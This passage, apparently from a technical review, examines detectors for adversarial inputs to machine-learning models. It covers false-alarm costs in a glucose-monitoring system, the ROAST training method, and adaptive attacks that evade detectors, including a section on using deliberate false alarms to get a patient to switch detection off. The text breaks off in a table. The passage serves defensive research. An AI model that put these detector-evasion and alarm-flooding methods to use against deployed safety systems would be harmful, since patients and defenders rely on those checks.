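In the diabetes data that Elnawawy and colleagues use, the sensor takes a reading about every five minutes, or 288 a day. With the three thresholds from the worked example, a detector checking these readings would raise about 3, 25 or 72 false alarms on a day without attacks. Three might be bearable, but 25 is about one an hour and 72 is one every twenty minutes.

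If one reading in 1,000 were attacked, the patient would face about two attacks a week, and the three thresholds would produce about 20, 177 and 504 false alarms in that time. Limiting false alarms to one a week would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, at which recall would be only 38%.

These numbers are based on the assumption that false alarms occur independently. Real ones would probably come in runs, because a glucose spike after a meal lasts for many readings. An app could group each run into one alert to interrupt patients less often. But patients whose glucose is hardest to control would still get the most alerts, because their clean readings look the most unusual.

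Elnawawy and colleagues (2025) prioritise recall. They argue that a missed attack can kill a patient, whereas false alarms threaten the system's availability, which they consider less severe. The cost rule supports a low threshold if the difference in harm is large enough. The right threshold depends on the size of that difference and on whether patients keep responding to alarms.

Elnawawy and colleagues (2026) use settings that strongly favour recall over precision. They set the thresholds of several detectors at the median training score, to match training sets in which half of the examples are attacks. To compare training methods fairly, they keep this setting when they train on clean data alone. A detector trained that way flags about half of all clean readings like those in its training data, or 144 a day. The experiment can still compare training methods, but the threshold would be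 unusable in a real sensor.

Detectors trained on clean data from all patients had a precision against the fast gradient sign method of 0.60 for nearest neighbours, 0.54 for the one-class support vector machine and 0.9996 for MAD-GAN. If half of the test readings were attacks, a precision of 0.54 is barely better than flagging at random. MAD-GAN did far better, but it would still raise about 0.4 false alarms for each attack it caught if only one reading in 1,000 were an attack.

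### Alarm fatigue

The cost rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful. But the more often a device is wrong, the less attention people give it, so each false alarm also makes the real ones less useful. Engineers and doctors call this alarm fatigue.

Axelsson found no intrusion-detection experiments on how people respond to false alarms, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. This research suggested to him that most people would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He expected that outside military settings they would probably ignore it altogether. For his own example, he argued that a security officer could learn to disregard alarms even when there were few enough to investigate. If so, the proportion of false alarms matters as well as their number.

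The medical evidence is more direct. Elnawawy and colleagues (2026) cite an observational study of alarms in intensive care and a study in a children's hospital. The latter found that exposure to alarms requiring no action was associated with slower responses to later ones. This doesn't prove that the false alarms caused the delays, since a busy ward may have more of both, but it is consistent with what Axelsson reports from industry. Both studies concern ordinary patient monitors, and whether patients at home react to an attack detector in the same way is unknown.

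Alarm fatigue could cancel a gain in recall. Suppose a patient responds to every alarm at the higher threshold, which raises three false alarms a day. The system then stops 75% of attacks. The middle threshold catches 95% but raises 25 false alarms a day, and catching an attack doesn't stop it if the patient ignores the alarm. If the extra false alarms lead the patient to ignore more than 21% of alarms, the middle threshold stops fewer attacks than the higher one.

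Fatigue matters less if the system responds without a person, for example by rejecting a flagged photograph or taking another sensor reading. False alarms then burden the people whose clean inputs it rejects and whoever handles their complaints.

### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can exploit these reactions. Axelsson repeats advice about burglar alarms, which he traces to 1948, that intruders should break in during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react to an alarm. An intruder could also cause false alarms deliberately instead of relying on those that already occur.

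Triggering an alarm should be easier than evading one, because the attacker has to raise the anomaly score but doesn't have to change the classifier's answer or hide the change to the input. In the glucose system, an attacker who can alter readings on their way to the phone could insert impossible jumps every few minutes. The patient would then lose automatic dosing advice, which is the denial of service that Elnawawy and colleagues have in mind. A frustrated patient might also switch the detector off or raise its threshold, and the attacker could then send a harmful forged reading.

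The usual error counts miss the case where a detector flags an altered reading that the classifier still gets right. The flag doesn't count as a false alarm, because the reading isn't clean, and the reading isn't a successful evasion either. A detector could therefore do very well on both recall and the false-positive rate and still be easy for an attacker to use against its users.

Attackers can manipulate thresholds that adjust automatically. Suppose a system adjusts its threshold to keep alarms to 100 a day, the most that staff can review. An attacker who submits 100 very strange inputs every morning would push the threshold above the scores of subtler attacks. Setting the threshold on a fixed set of trusted clean data prevents this, but the threshold then can't adapt to legitimate changes in the data. Limiting how many alarms each sender can add to the queue would also help where senders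 have stable identities. It would do little for the glucose sensor, where forged and real readings arrive under the same patient's name.

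## Training detectors on selected data to raise recall

Changing the threshold moves a detector along one ROC curve, so higher recall normally brings more false alarms. Training on different data can give the detector a different curve, but the new curve is better only if the detector ranks more adversarial inputs above clean ones. Retraining that only raises every score by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

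Elnawawy and colleagues (2026) try to improve the trade-off between recall and precision by choosing which patients' data a detector is trained on. Their method, ROAST, selects patients whose data are hard to attack and adds attacked readings to the training set. In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues tested an earlier version on 12 people with diabetes.

### How varied patients hide attacks

A detector trained on clean data learns the range of ordinary inputs. If the data come from patients who differ a lot, that range has to be wide enough to cover all of them. Suppose one patient's clean glucose readings average 110 with a standard deviation of 20, another's average 160 with a standard deviation of 50, and both follow normal distributions. A simple detector uses the glucose level as its score and flags anything above the level that only 5% of its training data exceed. If it is trained on both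 patients equally, it flags readings above 224. If it is trained on the first patient alone, it flags readings above 143, so it would catch a forged reading of 200 that the other version would miss.

The second version also flags 63% of the variable patient's clean readings, compared with 10% for the first. Both versions rank readings in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve, and leaving out the variable patient has only lowered the threshold. Real detectors use several vital signs or a sequence of readings, and for them the choice of training patients can also change the order. Experiments are needed to determine whether the new order is better.

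Elnawawy and colleagues expect selective training to improve detection because they regard the erratic records of some patients as noise. In the diabetes data, the patients who were hardest to attack tended to have the highest ratio of normal to abnormal readings. If a detector is trained mostly on normal glucose readings, a forged high reading should register as more anomalous.

### From simulated attacks to a training set

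ROAST starts by simulating attacks on every patient's records. The attacker controls one vital sign in each of three datasets: glucose in OhioT1DM (diabetes data), pacemaker rate in MIMIC (hospital records), and heart rate in PhysioNet CinC (intensive-care records for predicting sepsis). Published neural networks stand in for the confidential prediction models that hospitals and device makers use. The main attack uses URET, a black-box tool that searches permitted changes to an input without using the model's gradients. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction for a patient from a safe state to an unsafe one, such as from normal to high glucose.

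The attack's success rate varied widely between patients. Among six of the diabetes patients, it turned between 67.4% and 100% of normal readings into predictions of high glucose in the fasting scenario, and between 44.2% and 97.9% after meals.

The next step scores the impact of each change. Elnawawy and colleagues originally used

$$R_t=S\,(y_t-y'_t)^2,$$

where y_t is the model's prediction at time t without an attack, y′_t is its prediction under attack, and S is a weight for the harm. A change from low to high glucose has a weight of 64, because it could lead to a fatal dose of insulin, while a change from normal to high has a weight of 32. Turning a prediction of 65 into 185 therefore scores 64 × 120², or 921,600. Turning 90 into 210 is an equally large shift but scores half as much. The authors chose the weights themselves because they had no specialists to consult.

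The 2026 method squares the change in the vital sign itself and multiplies it by one regression coefficient per dataset. This removes the hand-picked weights, but it also removes the distinction between the two cases above, since a shift of 120 now scores the same from any starting point. A single coefficient scales all the differences between patients equally, so it can't affect which patients resemble each other. Elnawawy and colleagues report that the groups stay the same when the coefficient changes by up to 20%, but for this reason the result is weak evidence that the scores measure harm well.

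Each patient's scores over time form a profile. ROAST compares the profiles using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up similar patterns, so two patients with the same peaks at different hours count as similar. It then merges the most similar profiles step by step into a tree and cuts the tree at the largest gap, which leaves two groups. ROAST labels the group with the lower rate of successful attacks "less vulnerable" and trains the detector on that group alone.

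| Dataset | Patients selected | All patients | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| MIMIC | 889 | 13,000 | 7% |
| PhysioNet CinC | 11,299 | 40,336 | 28% |

Elnawawy and colleagues argue that these patients usually represent typical clean data better than the others. But these patients are a minority in every dataset, so the detector may flag most patients' clean readings as anomalous.

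To limit the resulting false alarms, ROAST adds attacked readings from the selected patients until they make up half of the training set, a step it calls outlier exposure. These readings are unlabelled. They are meant to "blend in" and widen the region the detectors treat as normal, which the selection had made too narrow.

Including forged readings in the training set should make attacks harder for a nearest-neighbours detector to catch. In the earlier example, a reading of 250 scored 60 because its closest clean values were 180, 190 and 200. If the training set also contains forged readings of 245, 250 and 255, the score drops to 3.3. Any gain in recall must then come from the choice of patients or from a lower threshold.

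### What happened to recall

The study covers three health datasets, two attacks (URET and the fast gradient sign method) and three detectors (nearest neighbours, the one-class support vector machine and MAD-GAN). It runs URET against each detector on each dataset, for a total of nine tests. The detectors train on roughly the first 80% of each record, and the tests use later data from both groups of patients.

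ROAST raised recall by 16.2% on average, compared with the usual practice of training on clean data from all patients. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 would count as 16%. More than half of the average comes from one test, in which the recall of the one-class support vector machine on MIMIC rose by 89.8%. If 16.2% is a simple average over the nine tests, the other eight gained about 7% on average. A simple upper limit on the pacemaker rate would have caught every attack in MIMIC. The largest gain on the diabetes data was 27.8%, for nearest neighbours, and the largest on PhysioNet CinC was 3.13%.

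Elnawawy and colleagues tested whether these gains came from the choice of patients or just from a smaller or more uniform training set. For comparison, they trained on random groups of the same size, on the more vulnerable patients, and on all patients with outlier exposure. Against the URET attack, training on the less vulnerable patients gave the highest recall on every dataset, although MAD-GAN did about as well on two of them when trained on all patients. This is good evidence that the choice of patients matters against that attack.

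The gains were smaller against the fast gradient sign method. Recall rose by 9.9% for nearest neighbours and by 1.88% for the one-class support vector machine, though the latter was not statistically significant. MAD-GAN showed no gain, so the average across the three detectors was 3.93%. One version of the paper reports 5.89%, which averages only the two detectors that improved.

Elnawawy and colleagues call these results early evidence that the benefit is not limited to one way of generating attacks, and say that tests with more kinds of attack would strengthen the claim.

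ROAST also cuts training time by 88.3% on average for the one-class support vector machine and MAD-GAN. That figure excludes the time needed to simulate attacks, which is about 25 minutes per diabetes patient, or five hours for all 12. Faster training of both detectors saves about half an hour on this dataset, so ROAST saves time overall only if the defender retrains the detectors many times or needs the simulated attacks anyway.

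### The false alarms behind the precision figures

Precision against URET fell in only one of the nine tests, from 0.594 to 0.565 for nearest neighbours on the diabetes data. Elnawawy and colleagues describe this as a drop of 4.97% that may be clinically acceptable. The number of false alarms grew much faster. A detector with precision p raises (1−p)/p false alarms for each attack it catches. If new training changes recall from r to r′ and precision from p to p′ on the same test set, the total number of false alarms is multiplied by

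$$\frac{r'}{r}\cdot\frac{(1-p')/p'}{(1-p)/p}.$$

This factor does not depend on the share of attacks in the test. The table applies it to the two cases in which precision fell, both for nearest neighbours. The results are approximate because averaging precision and recall over patients can change them.

| Attack | Change in recall | Precision before | Precision with ROAST | Change in false alarms |
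|---|---|---|---|---|
| URET | +27.8% | 0.594 | 0.565 | +44% |
| Fast gradient sign method | +9.9% | 0.6005 | 0.3932 | +155% |

The first row looks much like the effect of lowering a threshold. The second is a poor trade-off by almost any standard, because the detector catches a tenth more attacks but raises about two and a half times as many false alarms. Even when precision stays constant, false alarms grow in proportion to the attacks caught.

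The one-class support vector machine in the 2025 experiment provides the best evidence for a better precision-recall curve. Its recall rose by 16.8% and its precision by 7.5%. If its precision started near 0.54, its figure against the fast gradient sign method in the later paper, the detector caught more attacks with almost the same number of false alarms.

#### Thresholds that differ between training sets

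The thresholds Elnawawy and colleagues chose complicate all these comparisons. With them, the nearest-neighbour and one-class support vector machine detectors flag about half of their training data, even when all of it is clean.

With outlier exposure, half of the training data are attacks, and the same setting has a different effect. If the detector flags a share r of the attacked readings and a share f of the clean ones, then

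$$\frac{r+f}{2}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=1-r .$$

A detector with a recall of 65% would have a false-positive rate of 35% on data like the training set. Outlier exposure therefore changes the operating point as well as the training data. Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate would show whether outlier exposure improves the ROC curve or only moves the detector to a different point on the old one.

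The nearest-neighbours method in the 2025 experiment was a supervised classifier, which needs labelled examples of both clean and attacked readings. Its 27.5% rise in recall is therefore weak evidence of how much detectors trained only on clean data would gain. The 2026 paper uses an unsupervised version of the method and reports a similar gain of 27.8%.

#### The share of attacks in the tests

Elnawawy and colleagues don't state what share of the test readings are attacks, and that share determines whether a given precision is good. If half the readings are attacks, flagging every reading would give a precision of 0.5. The one-class support vector machine, at 0.54, would be only slightly better than that, and nearest neighbours with ROAST, at 0.3932, would be worse.

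If a quarter of the test readings are attacks, a precision of 0.3932 means that the detector is about twice as likely to flag an attacked reading as a clean one. It would then still be useful, but much less so than before ROAST, when it was 4.5 times as likely. The detector is worse after ROAST under either assumption, but its absolute quality remains unknown.

A balanced test also makes precision insensitive to false alarms. If a detector with a precision of 0.594 starts flagging every input, its precision falls by only about nine percentage points, to 0.5. Training with "minimal impact on precision" in such a test could therefore still produce a detector that raises too many false alarms to be usable on a real stream of readings, where attacks are rare.

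Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that every attacker in these experiments was oblivious to the detectors, so the results measure how well the detectors recognise the by-products of attacks on another model.

### Outlier exposure as its inventors meant it

ROAST borrows the term "outlier exposure" from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, but uses the outliers differently. In the original method, the model knows which training examples are outliers and learns to respond to them differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out the general loss, which for a classifier f has the form

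$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big].$$

The first term is the usual training loss on clean data. The second is computed on a separate set of outliers and is smallest when the classifier gives every category the same probability. λ sets the weight of the second term. With ten categories, a well-trained classifier might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a clean photograph of a cat, and give every category about 0.1 for an image of random texture. One minus the highest probability can serve as the anomaly score, which is 0.05 for the cat and about 0.9 for the texture.

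Hendrycks and colleagues found that this training significantly improved the detection of anomalies in images and text, including kinds absent from the outlier collection. It also reduced the tendency of generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to those photographs. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that large collections of random images improve anomaly detectors so drastically that specialised methods seem unnecessary.

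These anomalies are naturally unusual, whereas an evasion attack can receive a very low anomaly score. In the panda example, the clean photograph would score 0.423 and the adversarial one 0.007, so the clean photograph would wrongly be rated as more anomalous. Exposure to random images does not specifically train the model to correct this.

The two methods also push the boundary in opposite directions. In the original method the outliers are labelled, so the model learns to keep its region of ordinary inputs away from them, whereas ROAST's outliers are unlabelled and become part of the data that define what is ordinary. The original method's success is therefore not evidence for ROAST's version.

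### Training a detector against attacks on itself

A detector can also train on attacks that target its own anomaly score. *RODEO* (2025) combines such training with outlier exposure, using outliers generated by a text-to-image model. It finds that this helps if the outliers are varied and close to the normal data, but still different in kind. Closeness may matter because outliers that are too distant leave a wide gap between them and the normal data, which an attacker can exploit.

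*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) describes COBRA, a detector whose outliers are made from normal images. COBRA learns from images of one kind, such as undamaged bottles. It distorts a copy of each image with at least two strong changes, such as rotating it, erasing parts or shuffling its pieces. A separate model of the normal data then checks the copy, and if the copy still looks normal by a 5% significance test, COBRA distorts the image again.

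Next, COBRA learns features by comparing images. The usual method, contrastive learning, makes the features of two lightly altered versions of the same image similar and pushes all other pairs apart. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that this also pushes apart pairs that should be close together, such as two undamaged bottles, and call them "spurious negative pairs". COBRA keeps the usual comparisons but adds a loss term that separates each normal image from its own distorted copy, which gives more weight to the gap between normal and distorted images.

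During training, projected gradient descent changes the images to make this loss as large as possible, and the network learns from the changed images as well as the originals. The anomaly score of a new image is the negative of its similarity to the closest normal training image.

In the tests, the attacker raises the scores of normal images and lowers those of anomalies:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+y\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x A(x_t)\big),$$

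where A is the anomaly score, α is the step size, and y is +1 for a normal image and −1 for an anomaly. The attack takes 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. The table gives the average AUC over ten datasets.

| Detector | Adversarial training | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformaly | No | 0.88 | 0.04 |
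| ZARND | Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| COBRA | Yes | 0.84 | 0.66 |

An AUC of 0.04 means that the attacker has almost completely reversed the ranking. On MVTecAD, a set of product photographs with and without defects, COBRA reached an AUC of 0.75 under attack, compared with 0.30 for ZARND. Most of the improvement depends on the distorted copies, since COBRA reached only 0.11 without them. Replacing COBRA's loss with ordinary contrastive learning gave 0.59.

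Adversarial training raises the detector's AUC under attack but lowers it on unattacked images. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without attacks, its average AUC on unattacked images was 0.907, compared with 0.841 with adversarial training. If attacks are rare, the lower AUC applies to nearly all inputs, although the defender gets some protection on the few that matter most. Even with adversarial training, the detector's performance under attack is far from the low false-positive rates that a working system needs. At its AUC of 0.66, a random normal image scores higher than a random anomaly about one time in three.

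Some of the results under attack are also implausibly high. COBRA's AUC rises from 0.607 without an attack to 0.849 under attack on photographs of carpets, and from 0.928 to 0.964 on MNIST. An attacker can leave the images unchanged, so a fully effective attack can never produce a higher AUC than no attack. Either the attack failed badly in these cases or the figures contain errors. A different attack lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 0.623 to 0.607, so the true figures under the best possible attack are probably lower than the averages in the table.

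COBRA also has a different aim from a detector that guards a classifier, which has to flag images that an attacker has changed to cause a wrong label. COBRA should still accept a photograph of an undamaged bottle after an attacker has slightly changed it, so its training pulls the changed image towards the original. If an attacker adds a faint pattern to a cat photograph to make a classifier label it "dog", a detector trained this way would tend to treat the photograph as an ordinary cat and let it through.

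For that purpose, the training attacks would have to both fool the classifier and lower the anomaly score. ROAST's attacked readings only fool the classifier, so training on them does not expose a detector to readings that an attacker has made to resemble clean ones.

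## Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The defence's fourth premise is that no attacker can make such an input. Researchers test this premise by attacking the classifier and the detector together. Few of the detectors they have re-examined since 2017 kept much of their recall.

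### How an adaptive attack works

An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. An adaptive attack adds a penalty for detection. Against the kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta)+\ell_{\text{det}}(x+\delta)\big),$$

where δ is the change, ℓ is the penalty for the label, and ℓ_det is a penalty that reaches zero once the anomaly score is no higher than that of the median training image. Any threshold low enough to flag the resulting input would also flag about half of the clean training images.

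When the detector is a neural network, the attacker can treat "flagged" as one more class. For example, the attacker can combine a ten-digit classifier and its detector into a single network with eleven classes, which outputs the eleventh exactly when the detector would flag the input. If this network assigns an input to a wrong digit, the classifier has misclassified the input and the detector has not flagged it, so an existing attack works on the combined network without modification.

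An attacker can also copy the internal features of a clean image. To pass off a cat photograph as a dog, the attacker picks an ordinary dog photograph x_t and changes the cat photograph so as to minimise

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where z is the list of features at one layer of the classifier. If the match is close, the two images get the same label, and any anomaly score computed from those features alone is about the same for both. Tramèr and colleagues found that this simple method defeats many detectors. They expect it to work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, where a small change can rarely reproduce the features of another class.

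An attacker can usually fool the classifier while keeping the anomaly score low. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to change, and for very small changes, holding the anomaly score steady rules out only one of 3,072 independent directions. The detector can still make the attack harder by forcing a larger change. Researchers therefore report either how often an attack succeeds within a fixed limit on the size of the change, or how much larger the change has to be than without the detector.

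### The ten defences of 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences from seven papers. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes to the input that fooled only the classifier, and of those that also evaded the detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate trained detector | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
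| Trained detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about fivefold |

Networks trained to recognise attacks did worst against the adaptive attack. Grosse and colleagues had retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs, and Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network. These two detectors had caught at least 98% of oblivious attacks on MNIST, but the adaptive attack evaded both every time, and on CIFAR-10 it needed changes less than 5% larger than before. This is unsurprising, since both defences rely on a neural network with the same weakness as the original classifier.

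Kernel density did better on MNIST. A change of 3.81, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, would shift each by about 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice a change of that size. The detector gave no such protection on CIFAR-10, where it had already failed against the oblivious attack.

Dropout variance was the hardest detector to evade. When Carlini and Wagner built the variance into a combined network like the eleven-class one, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs. They attributed this to their search method. The variance depends on the classifier's probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude between inputs, so no single weighting balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. They then searched for inputs to which many copies of the network, each with some units randomly dropped, all gave the same wrong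 label, since the variance is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

If the study had stopped at the first attack, it would have reported 60% recall for the detector against an adaptive attacker. A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector works unless someone has worked out why the attack failed.

The fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 is the strongest result for any defence in the study, and Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one they did not completely break. But people still could not see a change of 1.1, which averages only 0.02 for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about five steps on the 8-bit scale of an image file.

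The other defences added little. One blurred each image before classifying it, but an attacker can treat the blur as an extra layer of the network, and evading it took no larger a change. The detector that relied on the last principal components, where MNIST's border pixels lie, missed attacks that altered only the earlier components. Classifying digits from their first 25 principal components alone nearly tripled the change needed to fool a simple network, but an undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool. The cascade and the two-sample test had already failed against attackers who did not take them into account.

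### Attackers who lack the detector's parameters

Carlini and Wagner tested whether keeping the detector's weights secret protects against attacks. They split the training data in two and trained one model on each half. They then gave the attacker full access to one model and ran the resulting attacks against the other.

Against the classifier with an extra "attack" class, 98% of the attacks carried over, with an average change of 5.3. The same procedure had the same success rate against an undefended classifier, with an average change of 5.1. An attacker with full access needs a change of 2.05, but in this test the attacker lacked the classifier's weights too. Secrecy about the classifier more than doubled the average change, and the defence added another 4%.

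When the attacker had access to the classifier but not the detector, 84% of attacks carried over to the inner-layer detector, and 98% did when the changes to the input were 28% larger. For the dropout detector on MNIST, 90% carried over, or 98% with changes 15% larger. For the kernel density detector, the attacker estimated the density from 5% of the training data while the defender used the other 95%, and the attack worked without a larger change.

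Tramèr and colleagues are less impressed by transferred attacks. They note that networks with the same design but different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and that the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The 2017 attacker had favourable conditions, with the same design, similar data and no fixed limit on the size of the change. The 2017 results show that hiding a published detector's weights gives little protection when the attacker can train a close copy. They don't measure how much a defender gains by keeping the design secret.

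### Combining weak detectors

Detectors that fail separately might still work together if an input that evades one tends to trigger another. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors from the earlier study on CIFAR-10: the separate trained detector, the inner-layer detector and kernel density. The system flagged an input if any detector did. The average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but people still could not see it.

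He and colleagues suggest that the combination helped so little because attacks on one detector often evade the others. They tested this by attacking each detector separately.

| Attack designed to evade | Evaded the separate detector | Evaded the inner-layer detector | Evaded kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trained detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
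| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

These figures only partly support the explanation. Kernel density hardly works on CIFAR-10, so almost any strong attack evades it. An attack on either of the trained detectors evaded the other only about half the time, so the two caught partly different inputs. The combination fails mainly because the attacker can directly minimise the highest of the three anomaly scores, instead of attacking one detector and hoping to evade the others.

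The same study examined two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. One was a form of feature squeezing that combined rounding, which removes small changes to many pixels, with smoothing, which removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, the adaptive attack succeeded on every image with an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 against rounding alone and 1.38 against an undefended classifier. In the view of He and colleagues, this is still very small, but that seems to understate it, since Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice a change of 3.81 on the same kind of image. MNIST suits the defence, because rounding and smoothing hardly affect digits that are already black and white.

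On CIFAR-10 the attack again succeeded every time, with a change of 0.60, compared with 0.21 for an undefended classifier. The adversarial images had a lower average anomaly score (0.17) than the originals (0.23). The attack on rounding alone had needed a larger change, 0.95, although evading the full detector should be at least as hard. It had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, which shows how easily an imperfect attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

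The other defence used a set of specialist classifiers, each trained on only some of the digits, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. He et al. found changes that made every relevant specialist agree on the same wrong digit. These changes had an average size of 2.50, 81% larger than those for a single classifier.

### The re-examinations of 2020 and 2021

By 2020 nearly every paper that proposed a defence also tested it against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors, and circumvented them all with attacks that were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

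#### Detectors that rely on noise

*The Odds are Odd* reported that its detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 within an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its anomaly score combines sensitivity to noise with unusual confidence. The paper tested an adaptive attack that made the wrong label resistant to noise, but the attack also maximised confidence, so it lowered one part of the score while raising the other.

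Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose class scores matched those of an arbitrary clean image from another class. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught only 10% because it applied more tests to each input and so needed more lenient thresholds to keep its false-positive rate down. When the attacker also averaged over the noise while matching the scores, recall fell to 0%, which is below the rate at which the detector flags clean images.

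Another detector, by Hu and colleagues, rejected images too close to a decision boundary, where random noise changes the label, and images too far from one, where a simulated attack needs more than a few steps to change it. The original adaptive test combined four goals in one loss, and its code left out a standard part of projected gradient descent. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one choice of loss and 32% with another, although the two normally give similar results.

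Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then moved it gradually back towards the original. At some point, the image usually passed both checks while keeping its wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacks.

Another detector, for speech recognition, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result agrees with the start of the full transcript. In tests, an attacker who wanted a particular false transcript succeeded every time, and needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 volume levels, compared with 41 without the detector.

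#### Class-specific detectors trained against attacks

One detection method, by Yin and colleagues, kept part of its robustness. They used adversarial training to train a separate detector for each class, which accepts clean images of that class and rejects slightly altered images of the others. In the "integrated" form, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The "generative" form has no separate classifier. It labels the image with the class whose detector gives the highest acceptance score, and rejects the image if even that score is low.

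Robust accuracy with detection is the share of examples that the system classifies correctly when clean and, under every allowed change, either rejects or still classifies correctly. At a false-positive rate of 5% and an L∞ budget of 8/255, Tramèr and colleagues lowered this accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% for the integrated form and from 55% to 37% for the generative form.

The original attack on the integrated form tried to raise the scores of all the detectors except the one for the correct class. This wasted much of the budget, because the attacker only has to get past the detector for the label the classifier assigns. The original attack on the generative form could even raise every detector's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best of the nine results.

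The researchers had expected this defence to resist their attack, and they think the new figures are close to the truth. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point. This is good evidence that some of the robustness is real, though a better attack could still lower the figures.

#### Keeping two aims from interfering

An attack that adds the two penalties together often pursues one aim too far and fails at the other. It may produce an image that the classifier gets badly wrong but the detector easily flags. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack that avoids this by working on one aim at a time and removing from each step the part that would affect the other. If the gradient for the classifier is (3, 4) and the gradient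 for the detector is (0, 1), the attack moves along (3, 0). For small steps, this makes the wrong label more likely while leaving the anomaly score almost unchanged. The method reduced the accuracy of four recent detection defences to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the attacks.

### Adaptive tests of the 2026 detectors

The failures of earlier tests suggest what to look for in a new one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a simple attack made for the particular defence, and warn against copying one that broke an older defence. Their case studies also supply more specific checks:

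- The adaptive attack should do clearly better than an oblivious one.
- An improvement in the attacker's loss should always bring the attack closer to success.
- Further steps and random starts should make little difference to the result.
- If the defence uses randomness, the attack should average over it at every step.

#### GeoDetect

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the vision-language model, the type of anomaly score and the rule for setting the threshold, but not which clean images the detector uses for comparison. The attacker uses a different batch of clean images to make the attack, which maximises its usual loss minus a fixed multiple of the anomaly score. The table gives AUCs for attacks on the image encoder, using Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with captions.

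| Model | Nearest neighbours, oblivious | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, oblivious | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional version | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but in these results the nearest-neighbour score did no better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL. LID did better on three of the models, but its AUC on the transformer version of CLIP was 0.32, which means that attacked images usually scored as more ordinary than clean ones. Both scores did better on COCO, another collection of captioned images, where the AUC for the same attack was 0.68 to 0.74 for nearest neighbours and 0.84 to 0.93 for LID.

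An attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore it, so an adaptive attack that is easier to detect than the oblivious one is a poor attack. Some of the other results fail this basic check. When the attack targeted the merged representation of image and text, LID's AUC on Flickr30k rose from 0.74 in the oblivious test to 0.90 in the adaptive test on ALBEF, and from 0.85 to 0.92 on TCL. The comparison is also uneven, because the adaptive tests on these two models used 32 images per batch and 20 neighbours, whereas the oblivious tests used 64 and 40. The AUCs don't show the recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

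#### USAD

In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic that the defender uses to test a window of inputs. Every image in an attacked window is adversarial, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and each test may raise false alarms on at most 5% of clean windows. The table gives the share of attacked windows that each test flagged.

| Test | 10 images, oblivious | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive |
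|---|---|---|---|
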